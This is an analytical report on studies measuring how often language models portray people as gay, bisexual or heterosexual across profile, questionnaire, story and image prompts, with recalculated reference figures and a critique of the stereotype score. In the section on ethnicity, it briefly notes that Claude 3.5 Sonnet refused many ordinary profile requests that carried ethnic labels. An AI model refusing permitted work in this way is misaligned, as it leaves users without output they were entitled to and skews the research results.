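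The paper's other summary measure, the stereotype score, compares groups with each other without using population figures. For each of gender, ethnicity and age, the researchers find the two groups whose answers differ most, then average the three differences. The paper's first version used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can grow without limit when an answer is common in one group and absent in another. The revision uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has a fixed maximum. Claude's score for sexual orientation with names fell from 7.958 to 0.182 because the formula changed, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

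### Recovering the reference figures

The results tables don't print the reference shares, but anyone can work them out from p and h. GPT-4o-mini's named men are a convenient case, with p = 0.93 and h = 2.26:

1. The square root of 0.93 is 0.964, and its arcsine is 1.303. Doubling this gives 2.606.
2. Subtracting h leaves 2.606 − 2.26 = 0.346, which must equal 2 arcsin(√q).
3. Half of 0.346 is 0.173, and the sine of 0.173 is 0.172.
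4. Squaring 0.172 gives q = 0.030, or 3 percent.

The next table compares the results of the same calculation for other groups with Gallup's estimates. Gallup's figures for men, women and all adults come from its 2025 interviews, as WHMI reported them. Its figures for the generations come from its early 2025 release.

| Group | Reference share in the study | Gallup |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 3% | 5.6% |
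| Women | 3% | 10.5% |
| All adults (the "neutral" group) | 7.6% | 9% |
| Generation Z | 32% | 22.7% |
| Millennials | 21% | 12.0% |
| Generation X | 15% | 4.8% |
| Baby Boomers | 7% | about 2% |

The appendix implies 3 percent for women, while the tables in the main text imply 2 percent.

These references contradict each other. If 3 percent of men and 3 percent of women are LGBTQ, the share among all adults must be close to 3 percent, not 7.6 percent, since very few people are neither men nor women. The generational figures don't fit either. All four are about 7 percent or higher, and three are far higher, so their average would be well above 7.6 percent.

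The 7.6 percent matches the title of a Gallup release that the researchers cite. In that release, Gallup put the share at 8.5 percent for women and 4.7 percent for men, which are better figures for the two sexes than the ones the paper used.

The lower figures may leave out bisexual people. In Gallup's 2021 data, about 2.5 percent of men were gay and about 2.3 percent of women were gay or lesbian, which round to 3 and 2 percent. Another 2 percent of men and 6 percent of women were bisexual. If the references came from the gay and lesbian figures alone, the study compared a count that included bisexual people with a population figure that excluded them. The paper doesn't confirm this. The mismatch would matter most for women, since most LGBTQ women are bisexual.

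The generational figures appear to come from a different kind of question. The researchers cite Ipsos' *Gender identity and sexual orientation differences by generation* (2021), an online poll of 1,005 American adults. It asked people whom they were attracted to and, separately, how they identified. The table below compares the poll's answers with the study's heterosexual reference shares, recovered by the same calculation.

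| Generation | Heterosexual share used in the study | Only or mostly attracted to the opposite sex | Identified as heterosexual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation Z | 63% | 63% | 54% |
| Millennials | 73% | 73% | 74% |
| Generation X | 83% | 83% | 90% |
| Baby Boomers and older | 88% | 88% | 91% |

The study's shares match the poll's answers about attraction exactly, although the answers about identity would have been the closer comparison. The origin of the LGBTQ reference figures is less clear, because no single combination of the poll's answers produces all four. For Millennials and Generation X, the figures equal the share of people attracted to their own sex or equally to both. Calculated the same way, the figure would be 35 percent for Generation Z instead of 32, and about 10 percent for Baby Boomers instead of 7.

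The poll also included only 104 members of Generation Z, and Ipsos gives a margin of error of plus or minus 11 percentage points for that group. Gallup interviewed far more people. According to Metro Weekly, an LGBTQ magazine that covered Gallup's 2025 results, 16 percent of adults under 30 were bisexual, 2.9 percent lesbian and 2.5 percent gay. These add up to about 21 percent, the figure that most closely matches the answers the models could choose from.

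### The excess with better figures

The representation ratios are much smaller when Gallup's figures are used as the reference. GPT-4o-mini's 93 percent for men's names is 31 times the study's reference of 3 percent, but about 17 times Gallup's 5.6 percent. Its 89.4 percent for women's names is 30 times the reference in the study's appendix and 45 times the one in the main text, but 8.5 times Gallup's 10.5 percent.

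Other measures of the gap change much less. Cohen's h falls from 2.26 to 2.13 for the men and from 2.13 to 1.82 for the women, and both remain more than twice the usual threshold for a large difference. The excess falls from 90 to 87 percentage points for the men and from 86 to 79 for the women. At Gallup's rate, about 28 of 500 randomly chosen American men would be LGBTQ, compared with 465 of GPT-4o-mini's 500.

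The other models give similar results. LGBTQ shares in the named samples are 15 to 18 times Gallup's current figures for men and 7 to 9 times for women. The smallest excess is 60 percentage points, for the women in Claude's profiles.

The study's reference figures for the generations were too high, so the excess is larger when measured against better estimates. In GPT-4o-mini's profiles, 94 percent of the people with typical Generation X names were gay or bisexual. That is about 6 times the study's reference figure and about 20 times Gallup's estimate.

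The name prompts specified no age, so the models may have described mostly young adults, for whom Gallup's averages for all ages are too low. GPT-4o-mini's ratio for women drops to 2.2 when compared with the high estimate of 40 percent for young women, but its ratio for men is still almost 8 when compared with Gallup's 12 percent for Generation Z men.

Politics raises a similar issue. GPT-4o-mini described nearly everyone in its named samples as liberal, and Gallup found that 21 percent of American liberals are LGBTQ. The average LGBTQ share for the model's men and women, 91 percent, is 4.3 times that figure. Young liberal women presumably have a higher rate than either young women or liberals in general, so a comparison restricted to them might show only a modest excess. It is much harder to find a group of men for whom the model's figure of 93 percent would be realistic.

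Nor can concealment in surveys account for the gap, since GPT-4o-mini's average is about three times even Deal's list-experiment estimate of 31 percent.

### Newer models

No one appears to have published a replication of this experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. A direct replication would be simple, since the paper includes the prompt and links to the data and code.

The closest comparison is the study by Amidei and colleagues, but it used personality questionnaires instead of names. Its models also date from 2024 or earlier. Most of the people they invented were heterosexual, including nearly all of those from Llama 3.1 70B, the model with the largest excess in the name experiment.

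*StereoTales*, from the AI-testing company Giskard, covers 23 more recent models and more than 650,000 stories in ten languages. It examines which demographic traits tend to occur together in the stories and whether people consider those associations harmful. It does not compare how often characters are gay or bisexual with population figures. The excess of 60 to 93 percentage points was measured in four models from 2024, and its size in current models is unknown.

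## How do the results vary with gender, age and ethnicity?

Sexual minorities were heavily overrepresented in nearly every group in the study, but their number and the mix of orientations depended on whether the prompt gave a name or a label. Three of the four models made most women bisexual and most men gay. When the prompt named a generation, the models described Baby Boomers as heterosexual and most younger people as non-heterosexual. First names typical of those generations made much less difference. The differences between ethnic groups are less reliable because Wang and colleagues used names that also signaled religion, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused many of the prompts with ethnic labels.

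### Gender

The table splits each model's sexual minorities into gay and bisexual people, as percentages of all the men or women requested. The last row gives Gallup's 2021 figures for American adults.

| Model and prompt | Gay men | Bisexual men | Lesbians | Bisexual women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names | 88.8 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 68.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labels | 96 | 4 | 0 | 100 |
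| GPT-4o-mini, names | 60.0 | 33.0 | 0 | 89.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, labels | 60 | 22 | 0 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, names | 79.6 | 19.2 | 14.8 | 80.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, labels | 96 | 2 | 6 | 94 |
| Command R+, names | 77.4 | 3.2 | 81.2 | 7.2 |
| Command R+, labels | 24 | 2 | 58 | 4 |
| US adults | about 2.5 | about 2 | about 2.3 | about 6 |

This pattern partly matches survey data. Gallup finds that bisexuality is the most common LGBTQ identity among women but not among men. In its 2021 data, about seven in ten sexual-minority women were bisexual, while men were split almost evenly between gay and bisexual. Claude, GPT-4o-mini and Llama exaggerated the pattern for women, making 84 to 100 percent of sexual-minority women bisexual. Claude also exaggerated it for men, with 16 gay men for every bisexual man in the name prompts. GPT-4o-mini's ratio of about two to one was closer to Gallup's.

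Two of the models wrote almost no lesbians. GPT-4o-mini wrote none in 500 profiles from women's names or in 50 from the label, although a random sample of 500 American women would include about 11. A sample of 500 women under 30 would include nearly 30, based on the Gallup figures in Metro Weekly. So a model can overrepresent LGBTQ people about ninefold and still have a representation ratio of zero for lesbians.

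Command R+, by contrast, made 81 percent of named women lesbians and 7 percent bisexual. The bisexual share is close to the real one. Gay men and lesbians accounted for almost all of the model's overrepresentation of LGBTQ people, so the link between women and bisexuality does not appear in all language models.

American women are more likely than men to identify as LGBTQ, but when the prompts used names, three models produced a higher overall LGBTQ share for men, most clearly Claude. Command R+ produced a higher share for women with both names and labels, and GPT-4o-mini did so with labels.

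### Age

The next table shows the percentage of sexual minorities in each generation. Each cell is based on 50 profiles, half of men and half of women.

| Model and prompt | Baby Boomers | Generation X | Millennials | Generation Z | Generation Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names | 54 | 94 | 96 | 100 | 90 |
| GPT-4o-mini, names | 82 | 94 | 90 | 100 | 88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, names | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
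| Command R+, names | 86 | 92 | 94 | 96 | 92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labels | 0 | 26 | 92 | 96 | 96 |
| GPT-4o-mini, labels | 2 | 52 | 100 | 98 | 78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, labels | 0 | 32 | 90 | 100 | 20 |
| Command R+, labels | 0 | 6 | 48 | 66 | 74 |

Only one of the 200 people labeled Baby Boomers was not heterosexual. This is roughly in line with Gallup's figure of 2 percent, at which a sample of 200 would contain four on average, and one or none about 9 percent of the time. It looks like a shortage of sexual minorities only because the study's reference figure is inflated. The models were badly wrong about Millennials, since 12 percent identify as LGBTQ but Claude, GPT-4o-mini and Llama put the share at 90 percent or more.

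Politics does not explain the Boomer result. GPT-4o-mini made 82 percent of its labeled Boomers liberal and still made 98 percent of them heterosexual.

With names, the age contrast mostly disappeared, except in Claude, whose Boomers were sexual minorities about half the time. The researchers compared the two kinds of prompt using Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both samples came from the same underlying share. For GPT-4o-mini, the difference was highly significant for Boomers and Generation X, but not for Millennials or Generation Z, nearly all of whom were sexual minorities with either kind of prompt.

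Other attributes show that the names carried information about age. GPT-4o-mini made 44 percent of people with Boomer names teachers, compared with 8 percent of those with Generation Z names. The names also affected which minority orientation Llama chose, though it made no one heterosexual. It made 60 percent of people with Boomer names gay and 40 percent bisexual, compared with 4 and 96 percent for Generation Z names. This shift matches the real trend between generations in Gallup's data.

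A name hints at a person's age, along with their sex, ethnicity and perhaps religion, but the model can still make the person any age, whereas a generation label makes the generation the subject of the description. One profile printed in the paper calls Generation Alpha a "tech-savvy and globally connected cohort" before it introduces a young woman. All four models made every person labeled a Boomer Christian, which also suggests that the label evoked a stereotype. The label results therefore show what a model associates with the words "Baby Boomer" and are a poor guide to how it would describe a 70-year-old if the prompt didn't mention a generation.

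Adding a generation label to the prompt also removed the strong association between men and homosexuality in Claude and GPT-4o-mini. When the prompt asked for a man, Claude made 48 of 50 people gay. Its 100 people labeled as Millennials or members of Generation Z included 50 men, but only one of the 100 was gay or lesbian, and nearly all the others were bisexual. GPT-4o-mini's results were almost the same.

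Generation Alpha has no benchmark, because Gallup's figures cover only adults and the oldest members of this generation were 11 when the companies released these models. Many of the profiles described adults, however. When given the Generation Alpha label, GPT-4o-mini made 38 percent of the people students and 16 percent software developers, and the young woman in the printed example works as a content creator. If such a profile depicts a future adult, the right reference would be a forecast of how today's children will identify. If it depicts a child, no comparable statistic exists for the sexual orientation that the prompt forced the model to assign. Llama made 68 percent of the group students. It also made 80 percent heterosexual, possibly because it more often treated them as children.

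### Ethnicity and refusals

The percentages below leave out refused requests, which affects only Claude. "Neutral" means that the prompt did not point to any one ethnic group.

| Model and prompt | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names | 83 | 67 | 100 | 82 | 96 |
| GPT-4o-mini, names | 82 | 88 | 92 | 86 | 98 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, names | 90 | 80 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
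| Command R+, names | 80 | 88 | 98 | 88 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labels | – | 48 | 21 | 54 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini, labels | 46 | 82 | 74 | 92 | 86 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, labels | 64 | 90 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Command R+, labels | 10 | 72 | 50 | 68 | 60 |

In all four models, Hispanic names produced more sexual minorities than White, Black or Asian names. The Household Pulse Survey also found the highest LGBTQ share among Hispanic adults, so the order has some basis in fact. But neutral names produced about as many sexual minorities as Hispanic names did, so the other ethnic names may have lowered the share rather than Hispanic names raising it. Some of the gaps are also small. GPT-4o-mini made sexual minorities of 46 of 50 people with Hispanic names and 41 of 50 with White names, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

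Religion is a likely reason for the lower LGBTQ shares. The study's "White" names, which came from New York birth data, seem to have been largely Jewish. The models described 72 to 82 percent of the people with these names as Jewish, and Llama made 24 percent of them rabbis. The models described 40 to 50 percent of the people with "Black" names as Muslim. A model that links observant religion with heterosexuality would produce lower LGBTQ shares for both groups, whatever it associated with being White or Black.

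With labels, White people had the lowest LGBTQ share in all three models that described them. In the Household Pulse Survey, the share was 11 percent among White adults and slightly lower among Black and Asian adults. Command R+ was close to the survey figure for White people, at 10 percent, but made 72 percent of Black people gay.

Claude's results can't be compared across ethnic labels, because its refusals depended on sex as well as ethnicity. The Black profiles it refused were all men and the Asian profiles it refused were all women, which left 25 Black women, 25 Asian men and one Asian woman. Twelve of the Black women were bisexual and none were lesbian, while 13 of the 14 Asian sexual minorities were gay. This matches how Claude portrayed women and men in general, so it isn't evidence of a difference between ethnic groups.

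Claude answered nearly all the Hispanic requests, but the results differed greatly between the two kinds of prompt. All 50 people with Hispanic names were gay or bisexual, compared with 10 of the 48 labeled Hispanic in the prompt. Neither figure alone is enough to say how Claude portrays Hispanic people. Wang and colleagues do not establish why Claude refused some combinations of ethnicity and sex and accepted others.

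### The stereotype score

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, on which the study's stereotype score rests, measures how far apart two distributions are, here from 0 (identical) to 1 (no answers in common):

JS(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

P and Q are the two groups' distributions, and M is their average. H is entropy, a measure of how mixed the answers are. With two possible answers, it is 0 if everyone gives the same one and 1 if they split evenly. If the groups differ, M has higher entropy than P and Q do on average, and the divergence is the difference.

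GPT-4o-mini's label results make a short example. It made 82 percent of men and 100 percent of women sexual minorities.

1. The average of the two groups is 91 percent sexual minorities and 9 percent heterosexual.
2. The entropy is 0.436 for this average, 0.680 for the men and 0 for the women.
3. The divergence is 0.436 − 0.340 − 0 = 0.096.

The largest divergence by ethnicity is between White and Asian people (0.194), and the largest by age is between Boomers and Millennials (0.929). The published score, 0.407, is the mean of these two values and the corresponding value for gender. Age accounts for about three quarters of the score.

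Every model scored higher with labels than with names. Scores ranged from 0.034 to 0.182 with names and from 0.316 to 0.626 with labels. The highest score, Claude's 0.626, is inflated, because the formula gives that number only if the White group, for which Claude wrote nothing, counts as completely different from another group. Without it, the score is about 0.49.

The score also does not capture the clearest gender stereotype in the study, because it compares only "heterosexual" with "LGBTQ". Claude's labeled men and women are all sexual minorities, so they count as identical and add nothing to the score. If gay and bisexual people were in separate categories, the divergence between these men and women would be 0.88.

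The score uses no population figures, so a model that matched Gallup's figures exactly would still have a divergence of about 0.08 between Boomers and Generation Z. That is small compared with 0.93, but it would come from an accurate portrayal. To tell accurate differences from stereotypes, we need to compare the model's differences with those in the population.

### Shifted averages and exaggerated differences

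van der Linden and colleagues made that comparison for race and gender in 41 occupations. For each demographic group, they related its share of the profiles in an occupation to its real share of the workers, and fitted a logistic regression. They read two things from it. The shift is how far the model's share lies above or below the real one in an occupation where the group's share is typical. The slope shows whether differences between occupations are larger or smaller than in the labor statistics.

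The models overstated the share of Hispanic workers by 9.4 percentage points in a typical occupation. They also exaggerated differences between occupations, with a slope above parity. For Black workers, the shift was 10.8 points downward and the slope was far below parity. The low slope was not a sign of balance, because the models left Black workers out of most occupations almost entirely.

For sexual orientation, generations can replace occupations in the comparison. Four generations are too few for a serious regression, but simple averages show the pattern. In Gallup's data, the average LGBTQ share across the four adult generations is about 10 percent, and Generation Z is 21 points above the Boomers. With names, GPT-4o-mini's average was 92 percent and the gap was 18 points, so it raised the average by about 81 points without exaggerating the difference between generations. With labels,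 its average was lower, at 63 percent, but the gap grew to 96 points, more than four times the real one.

The other models moved the same way. Llama had no gap between Boomers and Generation Z with names, but the largest possible gap with labels. Command R+ had the smallest shift with labels, about 20 points, and would seem by far the most realistic model if judged only by its average, but its generational gap was 66 points.

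Gaps in percentage points can mislead when shares are close to 100 percent, because there is little room for a difference. Odds, which logistic regression uses, avoid this problem. In the population, the odds of being LGBTQ are about 14 times higher in Generation Z than among Boomers. They were about 4 times higher in Command R+'s profiles from names, so this model did reduce the age difference. In GPT-4o-mini's profiles from labels, they were about 2,400 times higher, although that number depends on a single exception in each generation.

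Such extreme numbers arise when a model gives nearly everyone in a group the same answer. Van der Linden and colleagues call this modal output, and they found it for gender in most occupations. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium made every worker the same sex. The most frequent answer was sometimes unrealistic. For example, all four models in the audit made most chefs women, although women are 23 percent of American chefs. When output is modal, the shift and slope mainly reflect which answer the model gives most often for each group.

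GPT-4o-mini's labels for each generation fit this description, since it usually labeled Boomers "heterosexual" and Millennials "bisexual". It split Generation X almost evenly, making 26 of the 50 people bisexual and none gay. Because 25 of the 50 were women, the model may have usually made the women bisexual and the men heterosexual, but the published tables do not divide the generations by sex.

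## Do other prompts give the same result?

Other prompts gave very different results, sometimes from the same models. In the profile study by Wang and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B described most people as gay or bisexual. When a different team asked the two models to invent people from personality test answers, both made at least 96 percent of them heterosexual. When the team changed a few of those answers, Claude's LGBTQ+ share rose from 3 to 99 percent. In love stories, models have written very few same-sex couples.

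### People invented from personality answers

Amidei and colleagues used a short form of the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire with 24 yes-or-no questions, six for each of four measures: extraversion, neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low), psychoticism (explained below), and the habit of presenting oneself as more virtuous than people usually are. GPT-4o had answered all 826 questionnaires for an earlier project, in the role of university students in their late teens, about four in five of them women.

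For each set of answers, the five models had to write a "coherent and realistic bio" and fill in a form. The form's orientation field accepted any text and suggested no options. The table shows the percentage of LGBTQ+ and non-binary people, first with the original answers and then with answers the researchers altered to give the highest possible psychoticism score.

| Model | LGBTQ+, original | Non-binary, original | LGBTQ+, high psychoticism | Non-binary, high psychoticism |
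|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.9 | 29.2 | 94.1 | 88.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2 | 3.2 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.02 | 0.02 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the original answers, four of the five models wrote too few LGBTQ+ people compared with the reference share of roughly 20 percent for Americans of about 30. The representation ratio is 1.5 for GPT-4o, 0.16 for Claude and close to zero for the other three. The people GPT-4o wrote were not racially varied, however, as 99 percent of them were White.

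The results for Llama 3.1 70B differ most from those in the profile study. There, the model made 97 percent of the people with common first names gay or bisexual, but in the ten questionnaire runs it did so for only about two of the 8,260 people. Meta published the model's weights, so both teams could run the same model. The comparison is slightly less certain for Claude, because Anthropic released two versions of 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and Amidei and colleagues do not specify which one they used. A change of version seems unlikely to explain so large a difference.

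In their prompt, Wang and colleagues gave the model a name and three possible orientations, and told it to mention orientation in the description before listing it. Amidei and colleagues gave it personality answers, left the wording open, and put the orientation field before the biography. Neither team changed these features one at a time, so comparing the two studies cannot show which features matter.

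Claude's share of LGBTQ+ people had a standard deviation of 0.18 percentage points between runs. It would have been about 0.6 points if all 826 questionnaires had the same 3.2 percent chance of producing an LGBTQ+ person. Claude therefore almost certainly produced LGBTQ+ people from much the same questionnaires each time, about 27 of them. Its split between men and women varied as much as chance would predict, so it was not simply repeating its earlier answers. GPT-4o's standard deviation of 1.6 points is what chance would produce if every questionnaire had about the same 30 percent probability of producing an LGBTQ+ person.

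### What the "LGBTQ+" label covered

The researchers sorted the models' free-text answers into three groups: heterosexual, LGBTQ+ and unspecified. The LGBTQ+ group included gay, lesbian, bisexual, pansexual (attracted to people of any gender) and queer, as well as asexual (feeling little or no sexual attraction) and demisexual (feeling it only after an emotional bond forms). Some models also wrote "LGBTQ+" without naming a specific orientation. The published tables combine the LGBTQ+ answers, so they do not show how many people were bisexual or gay.

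The near-equal totals suggested that most of the LGBTQ+ people were non-binary, and in the high-psychoticism populations this must be true. For GPT-4o, 88.8 percent of the people were non-binary and 94.1 percent were LGBTQ+. These figures add up to 182.9 percent, so at least 82.9 percent of the people had both labels. For Claude, the overlap was at least 96 percent.

The order of the fields in the form may have contributed. The gender field came directly before the orientation field, and "heterosexual" is an awkward description of someone who is neither a man nor a woman, so a model was probably less likely to write it after writing "non-binary".

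If all the non-binary people GPT-4o invented from the original answers were also LGBTQ+, only about 1 percent of the men and women it invented from them were gay, bisexual or otherwise non-heterosexual, far below the share among Americans of about 30. The excess of LGBTQ+ people would then consist of non-binary people, who made up 29 percent of the people GPT-4o invented, compared with 1.7 percent of all adults in Shieh and colleagues' estimate from the Household Pulse Survey.

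### The psychoticism condition

Psychoticism is a personality trait, not a diagnosis, and psychologists associate it with aggression and antisocial behavior. Amidei and colleagues changed the answers on the psychoticism scale so that every questionnaire scored six out of six, left the other 18 answers unchanged, and ran each model five times. They know of no research that links high psychoticism with being LGBTQ+. They worry that GPT-4o and Claude connect minority identities with antisocial traits and so portray these groups as disordered.

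The questions themselves suggest a somewhat different connection. Those on the psychoticism scale ask whether the person:

- would worry about being in debt
- would take drugs with strange or dangerous effects
- prefers to go their own way rather than act by the rules
- thinks marriage is old-fashioned and should be done away with
- worries about mistakes in their work
- thinks it is better to follow society's rules

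None of these answers mentions violence or cruelty, and three concern marriage or social rules. A model that associates queer people with unconventional lives would respond to these answers even if it did not associate queer people with aggression.

An example in the paper fits this reading. From one set of original answers, GPT-4o wrote about Alex Morgan, a heterosexual woman and freelance writer in Boston. Raising the psychoticism score to its maximum required changing four answers, on debt, drugs, marriage and mistakes. From the changed answers, it wrote about Alex Carter, a non-binary freelance artist in Portland, Oregon, who sees marriage as outdated and is open to trying risky substances. The biography also describes Carter as principled and honest, which does not suggest an antisocial person.

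The researchers' concern is still partly justified, because the same set of answers includes indifference to debt and willingness to take dangerous drugs. And a share of 99 percent would be a stereotype even if unconventional people, like American liberals, were much more likely than others to be LGBTQ. Changing only the answer about marriage, and then only the one about drugs, could show which association drives the result.

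The association does not appear in all language models. Llama 3.2 3B made 99 percent of its high-psychoticism people politically progressive and none of them LGBTQ+. Llama 3.1 70B made 80 percent of them atheists, up from 2 percent, but only 3 percent LGBTQ+. Not every kind of extreme answer raises the share, either. With maximum neuroticism, the LGBTQ+ share rose to 40 percent for GPT-4o but fell to 1.4 percent for Claude.

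### Couples in stories

The largest study of prompts that do not ask for an orientation, by Shieh and colleagues, covers five models: ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. In late 2023, the team collected 1,000 stories per model for each of 100 prompts, or 500,000 in all. In a later summary, they describe the models as the most advanced from each company at the time.

The finding that fewer than 3 percent of stories had a non-heterosexual couple is based on a small part of that collection, 40,000 stories. They came from eight prompts about "two American romantic partners" who, for example, go on a date, do chores together or decide to move to a new city. The other stories are about students, workers, friends and siblings, or couples in which one partner depends on the other.

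Shieh and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 on 150 hand-labeled stories to pick out the words that revealed each partner's gender. They then compared those words with fixed lists, in which "they" and the title "Mx" marked a non-binary person. If a character had no listed words, they counted the gender as unspecified.

They took the reference distribution from the 2021 Household Pulse Survey, in which 3.3 percent of adults were gay or lesbian, 1.9 percent chose "something else" and 88.3 percent were straight. They left out bisexual people and those who did not know, because they cannot be identified from the pronouns in a story, and rescaled the rest to add up to 100 percent. This gave 3.5 percent for gay and lesbian people, which they split evenly between couples of two women and couples of two men, about 1.75 percent each. The median ratio of 0.28 for two women thus means such couples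 appeared in about 0.5 percent of stories, or one in 200. For two non-binary partners, the ratio of 0.04 corresponds to about one story in 4,000.

This reference is a share of people, used in place of a share of couples. The two shares would be the same if gay and straight adults were equally likely to have a partner. If gay adults were less likely to have one, the reference would be too high, and the models' shortage of same-sex couples would be smaller than it looks.

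Bisexual people also complicate the comparison. Suppose 5 percent of partnered adults are bisexual and one in ten of them has a partner of the same sex. Only 0.5 percent of partnered adults would then be bisexual people in visible same-sex couples, while the other 4.5 percent would look straight. A realistic collection of stories would therefore show about 4 percent same-sex couples, even in a country where 9 to 12 percent of adults are LGBTQ. Measured against 4 percent, the models still wrote too few same-sex couples, but by a smaller margin than when measured against the survey totals.

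The true share of non-heterosexual couples is probably even lower, because labeling errors can inflate the count. When the researchers checked 4,600 stories by hand, 98 percent of the gender labels were correct. Nearly all the couples were straight, and one wrong label makes a straight couple look non-heterosexual. If 2 percent of the labels in the couple stories were wrong, about 4 percent of straight couples would be misclassified, which is more than the entire non-heterosexual share the study found. The error rate in these stories must have been lower than that, but errors could still account for some of the couples counted as non-heterosexual.

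The pronoun "they" is particularly hard to classify. Before its extra training, GPT-3.5 often confused a single person called "they" with a group. A writer may also use "they" to leave a character's gender open, but the word lists classify that character as non-binary. This matters because some models avoid choosing a gender. Gillespie (2024), in *Generative AI and the politics of visibility*, gave three widely available tools the same prompts several times to see how much their answers varied. According to *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of gender in animal stories written by AI, Gillespie found that models from Microsoft and OpenAI often left the subject of an ambiguous story without a gender. A romance about such a character can't be clearly classified as straight or queer.

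*Experimental Narratives* (2023), which compares human and AI storytelling, had the same difficulty with stories about love between humans and artificial humans. For one model, it lists three stories with same-sex couples, not counting stories with characters who have names such as Alex or Max and go by "they".

### Stories that mention orientation directly

Shieh and colleagues also searched for characters whom the text explicitly called gay or transgender. They list 12 among 150,000 stories set in workplaces. In stories with unequal characters, ten had the weaker role, such as a client who needs help, and none had the stronger role. The other two were in the neutral stories. Openly gay and transgender characters most often appeared in stories about losing their home after coming out. In one from Claude 2.0, a social worker finds a foster home for a teenage girl whose parents threw her out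 for being gay.

Those 12 characters can't be used to estimate how many workers in the stories were gay, but they show that the models treated sexual orientation differently when they weren't filling in a form that included it. Being gay or bisexual was usually the reason a character in these stories was in trouble, whereas in the profile study it was an ordinary attribute of a teacher or software developer.

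The couples varied little in the love stories that Rios-Sialer collected from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The nurse was almost always called Sarah and her partner Marcus. They met during a hospital shift, exchanged small kindnesses and quietly fell in love. In one printed example, the opening referred only to "their partner", and the story still continued with Sarah and Marcus. When the opening used "his", making the nurse a man, most stories gave him a woman as a partner and a minority were about two men. The model's tendency to make nurses women therefore does not fully explain the lack of same-sex couples.

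The older models also often used the name Sarah, which appeared about 13,500 times in the 100,000 neutral stories about partners, friends and siblings that Shieh and colleagues collected. When a model repeatedly writes about the same couple, the share of same-sex couples in its stories depends heavily on whether that couple is same-sex.

### A small test with images

A magazine experiment from September 2026 gave a similar result for pictures, although it was far too small to measure anything precisely. Ball (2026), in *AI is making the world straighter*, an article for the British magazine *Gay Times*, reports that the magazine asked the latest version of ChatGPT ten times for a photorealistic picture of "a happy couple on holiday", kissing while taking a selfie, clearing its memory after each picture. All ten couples appeared to be a man and a woman. All twenty people were White, thin and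 apparently in their late twenties or early thirties.

Ten pictures without a same-sex couple are weak evidence of a shortage. If 4 percent of the program's couples were same-sex, a set of ten pictures would include none about two-thirds of the time. The result is even consistent with a true share of 26 percent. Ball also notes that the man stood on the left and held the camera in every picture. If each side were equally likely, the man would be on the left all ten times in only about one in 1,000 such tests. The pictures are therefore much better evidence that ChatGPT keeps producing nearly the same image than that it underrepresents gay couples. They also can't show whether bisexual people are underrepresented, because bisexual people look the same as anyone else in a photograph.

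### How the prompt types compare

The high shares all come from prompts that required the model to state an orientation. But Claude and Llama 3.1 70B also had to state one in the questionnaire study and nearly always wrote "heterosexual", so the requirement alone was not enough to produce a high share. The low shares in stories come from other models, mostly older ones, so part of the difference between stories and profiles could be due to the models. None of the studies gave the same model both a form with an orientation field and a request for a love story. The only figures for GPT-4o-mini and Command R+ come from the profile study, so nobody knows whether they would show the same large excess with other prompts.

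| Study | Models | Prompt | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Command R+ | Describe a person with a given first name and choose one of three orientations | Sexual minorities | 71–99% |
| Amidei and colleagues, original answers | GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.2 3B | Write a biography from personality answers and fill in an orientation in any words | LGBTQ+ people | 30% for GPT-4o, 0–3% for the others |
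| Amidei and colleagues, high psychoticism | The same five | The same, with the psychoticism answers changed | LGBTQ+ people | 94% for GPT-4o, 99% for Claude, 0–3% for the others |
| Shieh and colleagues | ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2, PaLM 2 | Write a short story about two romantic partners | Couples other than a woman and a man | Under 3% |
| Rios-Sialer | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Write a very short love story about a nurse | Same-sex couples | None in about 200 |
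| Ball | ChatGPT, September 2026 | Make a picture of a happy couple on holiday | Couples who look same-sex | None in 10 |

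## Why would a model name so many sexual minorities?

The profile study measured the excess but did not test what caused it. Wang and colleagues suggest that online text may name LGBTQ identities more often than majority ones, and that the people who rate answers during training may favor inclusive ones. Other possible causes are the list of options in the prompt, the tendency of trained models to repeat their most likely answer, and links between orientation and traits such as politics. None of these explains every result alone. The results best fit a combination in which the prompt and the training text make one answer modestly more likely than the others, and later training makes the model give that answer almost every time.

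### Writers seldom mention that someone is heterosexual

People tend to leave out what their readers will assume anyway. *The World of an Octopus* (2021), a study of how language models handle color, traces this habit to the philosopher Paul Grice's "maxim of quantity", a conversational rule about how much information to give. So things appear in text at different rates than in the world, which researchers call reporting bias. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives two examples from earlier work by Gordon and Van Durme. Web pages may seldom mention that grass is green. News stories mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may be more common.

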